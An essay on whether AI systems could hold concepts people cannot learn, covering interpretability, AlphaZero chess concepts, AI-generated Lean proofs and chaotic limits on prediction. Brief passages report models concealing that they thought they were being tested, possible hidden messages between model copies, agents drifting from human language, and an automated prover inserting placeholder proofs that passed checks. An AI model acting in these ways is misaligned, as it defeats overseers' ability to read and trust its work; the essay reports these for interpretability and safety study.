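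A third participant objects that Deutsch's passages about explanation are not about computation. This is a fair reading, because Deutsch treats being a general-purpose explainer as something more than being a computer. He guesses that every true AI would be such an explainer, and so a person. But then Turing's result no longer supports the claim about people, and the argument depends on the charge of supernaturalism. That charge is too strong, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural. Deutsch can reply that people are explainers, that chimpanzees are not, and that no mind is superior to an explainer, but this assumes what he needed to prove.

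Human language is open-ended, since people can add new words whenever they need them, but this doesn't make it universal in the sense Deutsch needs. Tally marks can record any whole number, and someone who knew only tallies might think they could record every number. A pair of tallies can also stand for a fraction, such as three marks over four, but only for someone who already has the idea of a fraction. A notation may be able to express an idea long before anyone thinks of it, or even if nobody ever does.

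It is also unclear who counts as a universal explainer. Many adults might never master quantum theory, even with eternal youth and a good computer, and Nagel's nine-year-olds certainly would not. If all of them are universal explainers, then a universal explainer may never understand a theory that others do. If some are not, Deutsch would have to say where the line between human minds falls and why there is no further line above it.

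### Possible in principle, impossible in practice

Several people in the LessWrong discussion raise the more practical objection that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no person or AI has. One of them argues that this limits which theories people can consider, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Another replies that people can always create more memory when they need it.

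More memory does not always help. Suppose the key to a problem is a connection between four facts on a list of 1,000. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four facts from the list, and someone who considered one combination every ten seconds would need about 13,000 years to try them all. Four facts fit easily into working memory, so a person shown the right four might see the connection in ten seconds. An ordinary computer could check the combinations quickly, but only if someone could specify in advance what kind of connection to look for. A mind that held all 1,000 facts in view at once might simply notice the connection.

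Even if Deutsch is right that such a mind would have no concept that people lack, it could in practice keep making discoveries that people would never reach on their own. People who have to deal with an advanced AI may therefore be at a severe disadvantage. If Deutsch is right, though, they would be much better off than bacteria, because they could understand its discoveries once it explained them.

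Wolpert also points out that what counts as universal depends on the type of machine. No ordinary computer can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. A computer with a device that could always decide this could solve problems that ordinary computers cannot. It still could not answer the same question about machines of its own type, so there could be a more powerful type above it, and so on without end. Nobody knows how to build such a device, and the laws of physics may not allow it. Until someone builds one, this is a weak reason to doubt that human computers are universal.

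### How to tell the difference

The two sides disagree about whether humans can explain consciousness. McGinn thinks human intelligence never will, while Deutsch, in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, said that nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery and that consciousness seems well worth understanding. A successful theory would show that McGinn was wrong, but continued failure might only mean that the problem is hard.

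Wolpert suggests several ways people might look for things they cannot conceive, such as connecting their brains to new devices, learning to communicate with whales, or hearing from extraterrestrials. He thinks people's successors, whether engineered organisms or AI, will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years and have far greater mental abilities. People could then ask them whether there are things humans can never conceive. But a plain "yes" would be hard to check, and if people could follow a full explanation of something, it would not be an example of what they can never conceive.

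Testing whether an AI can teach people what it knows would be more informative. Suppose an AI can reliably predict how new materials behave, and no human theory does nearly as well. The AI could teach a group of scientists for years, with whatever notes and software they wanted, and examiners could then give them new problems to solve without its help. Their scores should rise, perhaps very slowly, if the subject were only difficult, but should stay where they began if it required a concept the scientists could never form. Any improvement from the notes and software would suggest that the scientists had been short of memory or speed.

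Ten years without progress would be evidence that the subject is closed to the scientists, but not proof, since the AI might be a poor teacher. Suppose ten years of good teaching produce measurable progress four times out of five when a subject is merely difficult. Ten years without any progress would then be five times as likely if the subject were closed as if it were merely difficult, so someone who had put the odds of closure at 1 to 100 should raise them to 1 to 20.

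Researchers could use a small AI model as the pupil, teach it a subject they already understand, such as quantum mechanics, and give it as much time and external memory as it could use. This would show whether a more limited mind can catch up with enough scaffolding, and they would not have to wait for an AI that knows more than they do. They could also see what the pupil was missing, which is the advantage Conitzer found in ants.

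## Machine concepts and machine proofs that people struggle to follow

A teaching test of that kind could take years, but researchers can already look inside today's AI systems for ideas that people lack. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They start by separating four things people may mean when they call an AI alien.

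The AI may be far more capable than people at tasks they recognise, as chess engines are. It may have strange goals. Some writers suspect, for instance, that a chatbot's helpful manner is only a role played by an agent with other goals, but people could still describe those goals. The AI may come up with ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. Or it may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. This last possibility interests Pierucci and colleagues, who call such distinctions xeno-representations, from the Greek for "stranger".

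A xeno-representation is not necessarily a case of cognitive closure, because people might one day form the concept they now lack. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, where 8 + 7 makes 3. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using the mathematics of waves that Joseph Fourier developed in the early nineteenth century. Park points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they already knew this mathematics. For someone in 1700, the same network would have contained a xeno-representation.

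### Finding a pattern before knowing what it means

A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers usually search these for concepts they already have. To study refusal, for example, they can compare a model's activations when it refuses a request with those when it answers one. One team found a pattern whose removal made models refuse much less often. But such a search can find only the concept the researchers chose to look for. Pierucci and colleagues therefore think the familiar concepts in published findings reveal little about what else a model contains.

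They suggest starting from the model instead. Researchers would first look for a pattern of activations that recurs across many prompts, then strengthen or remove it and record how the model's behaviour changes. To rule out mere disruption, they would compare this with the effect of equally large changes in random directions. They would then repeat the test on new data with a procedure fixed in advance, and try to say what the pattern means only after that. The pattern becomes a candidate xeno-representation if its effects stay the same while explanations of it all fail or keep changing.

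The effects of a pattern inside a model need not make sense to anyone. In one hypothetical example from Pierucci and colleagues, a pattern makes the first and fifteenth words of an answer more likely to contain the letter *a*. In another, a pattern responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected ending to a musical phrase, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. A person might call all of these broken expectations, although the model could be tracking something more precise. Pierucci and colleagues don't report any actual xeno-representations.

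The first two steps are sound, and researchers already use them. The last step is weaker, since people may fail to explain a pattern just because they haven't tried for long enough. It would help to show people many examples and see whether they learn to predict when the pattern will be active. If they do, they have acquired the concept, even if they can't put it into words.

### More properties than descriptions

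Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has room for distinctions that nobody can describe:

1. A property of a model's internal states is any set of those states, such as all the states in which it is about to refuse a request.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so one could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list, with the shortest first.
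3. If a model has infinitely many possible states, there are more sets of states than entries on any numbered list, as the mathematician Georg Cantor proved.
4. Some properties therefore have no description.

This argument is valid, but it doesn't show that machines have concepts beyond human reach. It applies equally well to a cup of tea. If the tea's temperature can take any value within some range, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, but nobody would conclude that tea has such concepts. Moreover, any distinction a computer program can draw has at least one description, the program itself, which is a finite string. A trained model on a real computer is a program together with a finite list of numbers, so it cannot use any of the properties that the argument shows to be indescribable.

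Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real models have a finite number of states, so the problem becomes how long the descriptions of their properties must be. A system with *N* states has 2ᴺ properties, and most can be described only by saying, for nearly every state, whether it has the property. For a 40-bit system, that takes about 1.1 trillion yes-or-no answers. Counting properties cannot show whether trained models rely on distinctions that have no description short enough for people to work with, and Pierucci and colleagues leave this more useful question to experiment.

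### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest. When AlphaZero searches ahead, it prefers some continuations to others. They assumed that such a preference often has a reason, and that the reason appears as a direction in the network's activations. To find it, they looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, that gives the preferred continuation at least as high a score as a rejected one at every step *t*:

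v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and rejected continuations. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. One such direction might represent how active a player's pieces are, if AlphaZero prefers moves that make them more active.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers used positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not consistently represent them better than human games did.

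Their human pupils were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

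| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If studying had made no difference, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time.

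Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published error implies.

It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues concede that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less open to this. They could have checked by teaching some grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI pupil. Without that comparison, the study is a proof of concept, as they call it.

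One puzzle shows what a player may have learned. The grandmaster playing White moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of the four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

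Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept but warn that their explanation may miss some of its depth. If the player did learn it, they learned it from a machine without anyone having fully described it. Failing to describe a concept is therefore poor evidence that people can't learn it. However, the study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues chose ones that were easy to teach, at least to another AI.

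### What language models have inside

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so one would expect them to contain many human concepts. Until recently, though, researchers struggled to find these concepts in a network's neurons, the units that each produce one number. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

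In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that this was largely a mistake. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in much larger models.

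He attributes much of the apparent mixing to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. In image networks, he also found that having fewer neurons led to a coarser model rather than to neurons that combined unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

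Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak responses are included. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These results are evidence against language models being mostly alien inside. They are also less vulnerable to the objection that researchers find only what they look for, because in an audit researchers start with the neurons and then work out what each one does. A human judge may still accept a label that only roughly fits, such as "broken expectation". Cammarata counts each neuron twice, so in a network with a million neurons, the 2% to 4% he does not yet understand would be 40,000 to 80,000 cases. A xeno-representation could also be a pattern spread over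 many neurons, each of which makes sense by itself.

Knowing what each neuron responds to is also much less than knowing how millions of them produce an answer, as Simon's definition of a complex system would suggest. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

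Lindsey reports more progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model being studied. They train one copy to describe activations in writing and the other to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A closer reconstruction indicates that the description carried more information. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

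This is valuable because what a model writes about its situation can be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues report that Anthropic told some Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up let them reach other organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

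Translation into text could also help find xeno-representations. A good candidate would be any part of a model's activity that affects its behaviour but that the second copy cannot reconstruct from a readable description of any length. A successful reconstruction is harder to interpret, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle hide information in the choice of words. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence against a misbehaving model.

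Future training may also make models' concepts less familiar to people. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents started out using human language, then drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing a task together. The agents still understood one another. Models that learn mainly from other models would be under less pressure to keep to human concepts, so evidence from today's models may not apply to them.

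### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, people can be sure that an AI is right before they understand its reasoning. Mathematicians write proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof takes two even numbers, *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and claims that their sum is *k* + *m* added to itself. The kernel accepts this only if the rules of addition give

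(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)

If the proof used *k* instead of *k* + *m*, the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks proofs without understanding what even numbers are for, and it makes no difference whether a proof came from a professor, an AI or a lucky guess. Checking a proof with a million steps takes more computing time than checking this one, but accepting the result requires no more trust.

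People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when working with non-negative whole numbers. A reader who doesn't know this could misunderstand a valid theorem. People also have to check the definitions and assumptions, because an impossible assumption allows one to prove anything.

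Park gives two examples from attempts to put an AI proof into Lean. An automated system needed results that were missing from Lean's libraries, so it filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team finished the proof by assuming two deep theorems, so Lean had confirmed only that the conclusion follows if those theorems are true. Mathematicians had good reason to believe them, but because of human work rather than anything checked in Lean.

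### The unit distance problem

The proof in both attempts concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four others at that distance. Every pair involves two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs. A grid with a spacing of a fifth of a unit has more. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away, so each point has 12 others at that distance, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

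Finer grids can do better still, but the improvement is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids, and mathematicians believed this for 80 years. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with more pairs than it allowed. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a field developed for quite different purposes.

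Specialists understand this proof well. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified it and explained it in familiar terms. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the proof to the leading journal *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation. Another, Will Sawin, published an explicit lower bound for the same problem that month, so people were already working with the result. But the nine said that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the AI's argument before other mathematicians could understand it.

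The proof is alien only in that people had not thought of it. People had invented its tools, and the AI's achievement was finding that they applied to a problem about points on a plane. Gowers observed in August 2026 that AI's successes in mathematics had mostly been counterexamples, which it found by drawing on wide knowledge and exploring paths that people would consider unpromising. This kind of search resembles the earlier puzzle of finding four connected facts in a list of 1,000.

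### A proof that nobody had read

OpenAI's next major proof was much harder to absorb. On 8 September 2026, the company announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the equations. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It runs to 166 pages, plus 616,000 lines of Lean code. When he wrote his essay shortly afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read it all.

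A proof can be readable even if people haven't read it. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person could get through the Lean version in about 214 days, though they might still not see why the argument works. The 166 pages are a better place to start. The strategy also builds on work that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had done by hand on simpler equations. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had taken the same approach further with some help from AI, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

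Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving famous problems is only a proxy for mathematicians' real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating these problems as benchmarks.

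Gamburd is more alarmed. He believes that for three centuries, apart from a few disputed cases, every theorem mathematicians accepted was understood by at least one person, and that OpenAI's proof ended this. He expects AI to produce proofs too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because developers reward a system when Lean accepts its proof, whether or not a person could read it.

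AI proofs break with the past less sharply than Gamburd suggests. Mathematicians already rely on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Few mathematicians, if any, have read all of it. Different people understood different parts, as physicists did with the discovery of the Higgs boson. But Gamburd is right that if an AI writes the whole proof, perhaps no one will understand even part of it until someone studies it.

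He is also right about the reward, but developers could change it to favour shorter proofs, or proofs that an AI can teach to mathematicians. Even a result that nobody understands is better than no result, because once mathematicians know that a statement is true, they can stop looking for counterexamples and start looking for the reason. The medallists' complaint is about whether anyone will look for the reason once the famous problem has been solved and the company has moved on to the next one.

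None of these proofs shows that AI has mathematical concepts that people lack. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that would come closer to showing this. He would give an AI the statement of a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916, but no other human mathematics, and ask whether the conjecture is true. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using a large body of abstract theory. Sarnak expects the AI to fail because it would not have such theories. If it succeeded, it might have found an elementary proof that people had missed or invented a theory of its own. Such a theory would be an excellent place to look for xeno-representations.

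Few of the things people want to know about an advanced AI's plans are theorems. Park proposes that when an AI's reasoning has serious consequences, it should have to state its most important claims in a form that a computer can check. This would catch faulty logic, but Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question. For example, Lean could confirm that a bridge will stand if the wind never exceeds a certain speed, but someone would still have to measure the wind to test that assumption.

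## Weather forecasting and limits that bind every mind

An engineer can measure the wind at a bridge today but cannot predict the wind there on a particular day fifty years from now. A far more intelligent AI almost certainly could not predict it either, because disturbances too small to measure today will by then have changed the weather completely. People cannot foresee everything such an AI might do, but they can sometimes know what it will be unable to do, because some physical limits apply to every mind.

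### How small errors grow

Physicists call a system chaotic if small differences between starting states grow exponentially, until the states resemble each other no more than two picked at random. One example is the rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the digit in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.582917..., the rule gives 0.82917..., then 0.2917.... The rule is deterministic, but each step moves every digit one place to the left, so an observer who has measured only the first six digits knows nothing about the number after six steps. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely reveals three more digits, which is enough for three more steps. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the answer depends on digits that the observer hasn't measured.

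Forecasters face a similar problem. They estimate the present state of the atmosphere from satellites, balloons and weather stations, and a computer works out how that state will change. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formula for how long such a forecast lasts. If an error starts at size δ₀ and grows at a rate λ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

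T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

If errors double every two days, the time an error takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is two days multiplied by the number of doublings between them. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten doublings, or 20 days. Because the added time grows only with the logarithm of the gain in precision, another 20 days would require measurements a million times better than the original ones.

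Suppose someone knew the position of the air to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and the forecast failed once errors reached 1,000 kilometres. The error would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁶, which takes about 53 doublings. At two days each, that is 106 days. At the scale of atoms, heat and quantum effects add randomness that no instrument can remove.

These figures assume that the forecaster's equations are perfect, that nothing disturbs the system from outside, and that errors of every size grow at the same rate. The last assumption is wrong for the atmosphere, and correcting it makes long forecasts even harder.

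### Low ceilings and ample headroom

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at practically everything. In 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson answer that approximate knowledge of the present would not be enough to predict the future even approximately, even if exact knowledge would allow exact prediction. They consider a mind whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics, so its limits also apply to any less powerful AI.

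They describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human ability. Some, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead, can't be done well even by a superintelligence. They accept that many other tasks leave ample room for improvement, so their argument is compatible with an AI that is far better than people at science, strategy and engineering.

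Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not. Under the multiplication rule, almost every starting number produces each digit about a tenth of the time, though nobody can know the hundredth digit without measuring it. Forecasters can likewise be confident that London will be warmer next July than next January. But Heninger and Johnson warn that even the averages may be unpredictable in some chaotic systems, either because the statistics themselves change unpredictably or because the system settles into different patterns depending on how it starts.

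They suspect this matters for people too. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies microscopic randomness into different decisions. If it does, no observer could reliably predict everything a person will do, and a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely over the long term.

Limits on prediction would give people only limited protection from an advanced AI. A con artist doesn't know what a victim will say next, but adjusts to each answer. An AI that talks to a million people could succeed by knowing what persuades most of them. Much of what people do is also easy to predict, such as whether they will go to work tomorrow.

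Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos makes it harder to copy a brain in software, which gives some reason to expect that human-level AI will be hard to build. This argument is less convincing, because a useful artificial mind does not have to do exactly what a particular brain would have done. Developers have since built very capable systems without copying a brain.

### Where the two-week limit comes from

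Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Meteorologists have long put the ultimate limit at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace that figure to a 1966 report in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days.

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a different reason for expecting a limit. Air moves on many scales, from gusts to storm systems, and errors grow much faster in small eddies than in large ones. Each further improvement in detail therefore gains less time than the last. Physics Today (2024) illustrates this with a weather model that divides the air into boxes and can predict seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes adds three and a half days, halving it again adds half as much as that, and so on:

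7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) = 14 days

Making the boxes smaller never extends the forecast past two weeks. Valadão and colleagues reach a similar result for turbulent fluids. In the range of errors that matters for weather forecasts, the time available is proportional to Δ² − δ₀², where δ₀ is the initial error in the flow's speed and Δ is the largest tolerable error. If δ₀ is already a tenth of Δ, eliminating it makes the forecast only about 1% longer. The logarithmic formula applies only to errors smaller than the speed variations of the smallest eddies, which no weather model can resolve.

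This argument is strong, but it depends on simplified theories of turbulence and is not a proof about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim cite longer estimates. In detailed simulations, the limit was about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. In another study, averages of many forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days.

Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports a much higher figure of about 129 days, calculated by the atmospheric scientists Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. By their calculation, this is how long sunlight takes to replace all the atmosphere's energy. They argue that sunlight constantly brings in random disturbances, so no information about the atmosphere's present state can survive beyond that point. Chaos could destroy the information much sooner, so the figure is only an upper bound and does not show that anyone will ever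 forecast the weather four months ahead.

### Hurricane forecasts since 2018

Forecasters can also mistake the limit of their methods for a limit in nature. In *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* (2018), Landsea and Cangialosi of the US National Hurricane Center noted that forecasts of hurricane paths had recently improved more slowly, or perhaps not at all. NOAA's *On the Limits of Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction* quotes them as asking whether the limit "is near or has already been reached". Feifan Zhou and Toth studied the same data and replied in 2020, and Toth told Physics World that they had put the limit at least decades away.

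In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* whose three-day storm forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes this as about a decade of progress at the earlier rate. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the gain of about a day applied to forecasts of their paths, their strength and the extent of their winds. The model learned from global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Meteorologists had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required very fine detail, but this model uses a grid of 28-kilometre squares, and its developers do not fully understand why that is enough.

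The model has also done well in live forecasting. In late October 2025, a hurricane researcher whose results TechSpot reproduced found that it had predicted hurricanes' paths and strength more accurately than any other model that season. Google DeepMind reports that it helped the National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, which allowed the center to issue an early warning. Together with the test on earlier storms, these results show that hurricane forecasting had not reached its limit in 2018. They have little bearing on the two-week limit, because the forecasts cover only a few days.

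### Thirty-three days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit more directly, using GraphCast, an earlier AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the actual weather. They then repeatedly made slight changes to the estimated starting state to reduce the error. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such estimates, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases calculated with greater numerical precision, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and retained some measurable skill for 33 days.

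If errors in small eddies always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should work this well. But forecasters could not use the method to predict next month's weather, because it requires knowing that weather in advance. The altered starting states might also have been compensating for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put them into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

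Vonich and Hakim have since strengthened this objection themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters separately for each forecast. This reduced the ten-day error by about as much as altering the starting state had. The original improvement therefore does not show that the altered starting states were closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

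Another interpretation is that the two-week limit applies only to forecasts of the atmosphere's complete state. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that slow, large-scale patterns remain predictable for longer. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applies this idea in an AI model that forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather. The model beats the leading European physics-based system on several measures when forecasting five to six weeks ahead. In Hayek's terms, this is pattern prediction, which does not require knowing whether it will rain on a given afternoon.

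### Forecasting better by leaving things out

AI models also can't reliably show how far ahead the weather can be predicted in principle, because small errors grow too slowly in them. LMU Munich's *Current AI weather models cannot simulate the butterfly effect* (2024) warned that one model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer models still fail to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

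Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that omit small, fast movements of the air. They first studied a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on a complete record reproduced the butterfly effect but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on a coarse record of those variables. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Errors grew more realistically in its version with one-hour steps, but that version gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.

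Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the coarser models learn the average effect of small movements without reproducing the errors that grow from them. A coarse model can therefore predict better than a detailed one, even when the detail is accurate. But the lack of rapid error growth in such a model is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

### Benthall's argument about data

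The limits described so far come from imprecise measurements of the present. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) makes a broader argument about data, in reply to Bostrom's warning that an AI might rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Benthall reasoned that an AI can improve its predictions in only four ways: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. Accuracy cannot exceed perfection, and hardware limits speed. An agent's starting assumptions are whatever it believes before seeing any data, so he thought it had no intelligent way to improve them. That left new data, which an AI cannot obtain by thought alone.

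The sound part of this argument follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. For two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and some data D,

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If the data are equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, old weather maps are equally likely whether a coin tossed this morning in a locked room landed heads or tails, so no amount of thought about them will reveal how it landed.

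However, Benthall doesn't show how much more an AI could learn from existing data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data, but today's AI models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next, whereas neural networks learn relationships that also apply to days unlike any in the record. Researchers found this better approach by trying different methods, and an AI could do the same. Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive, and it gives little reason to accept his conclusion that people who worry about AI should focus elsewhere.

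### Acting without a long forecast

An agent may get what it wants even where prediction has a firm limit. Nobody can say which way a broom standing on its handle will fall, but many people can balance one on a palm by moving their hand whenever the broom tilts. They need to predict its movement only for the fraction of a second that the hand takes to respond.

Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that an agent can remove half of the error every six hours. The error grows by about 9% in six hours, and the correction then cuts it to about 55% of its starting size. After a day, about 9% of the original error is left, whereas without corrections it would have grown by 41%. In practice, new disturbances and imprecise measurements prevent the error from reaching zero, but corrections can still keep it from growing.

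Sensitivity to small pushes can help an agent that knows where to push. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send the spacecraft ISEE-3, built to study the solar wind, to a comet. They could calculate what each burn would do, but nobody can calculate how a butterfly will affect a storm weeks later. Valadão and colleagues found in a simplified model of turbulence that friction first shrinks a very small disturbance, sometimes until it is indistinguishable from the random motion of molecules. An agent therefore cannot use a single push to bring about a chosen result beyond the limit of prediction, and has to keep making corrections instead.

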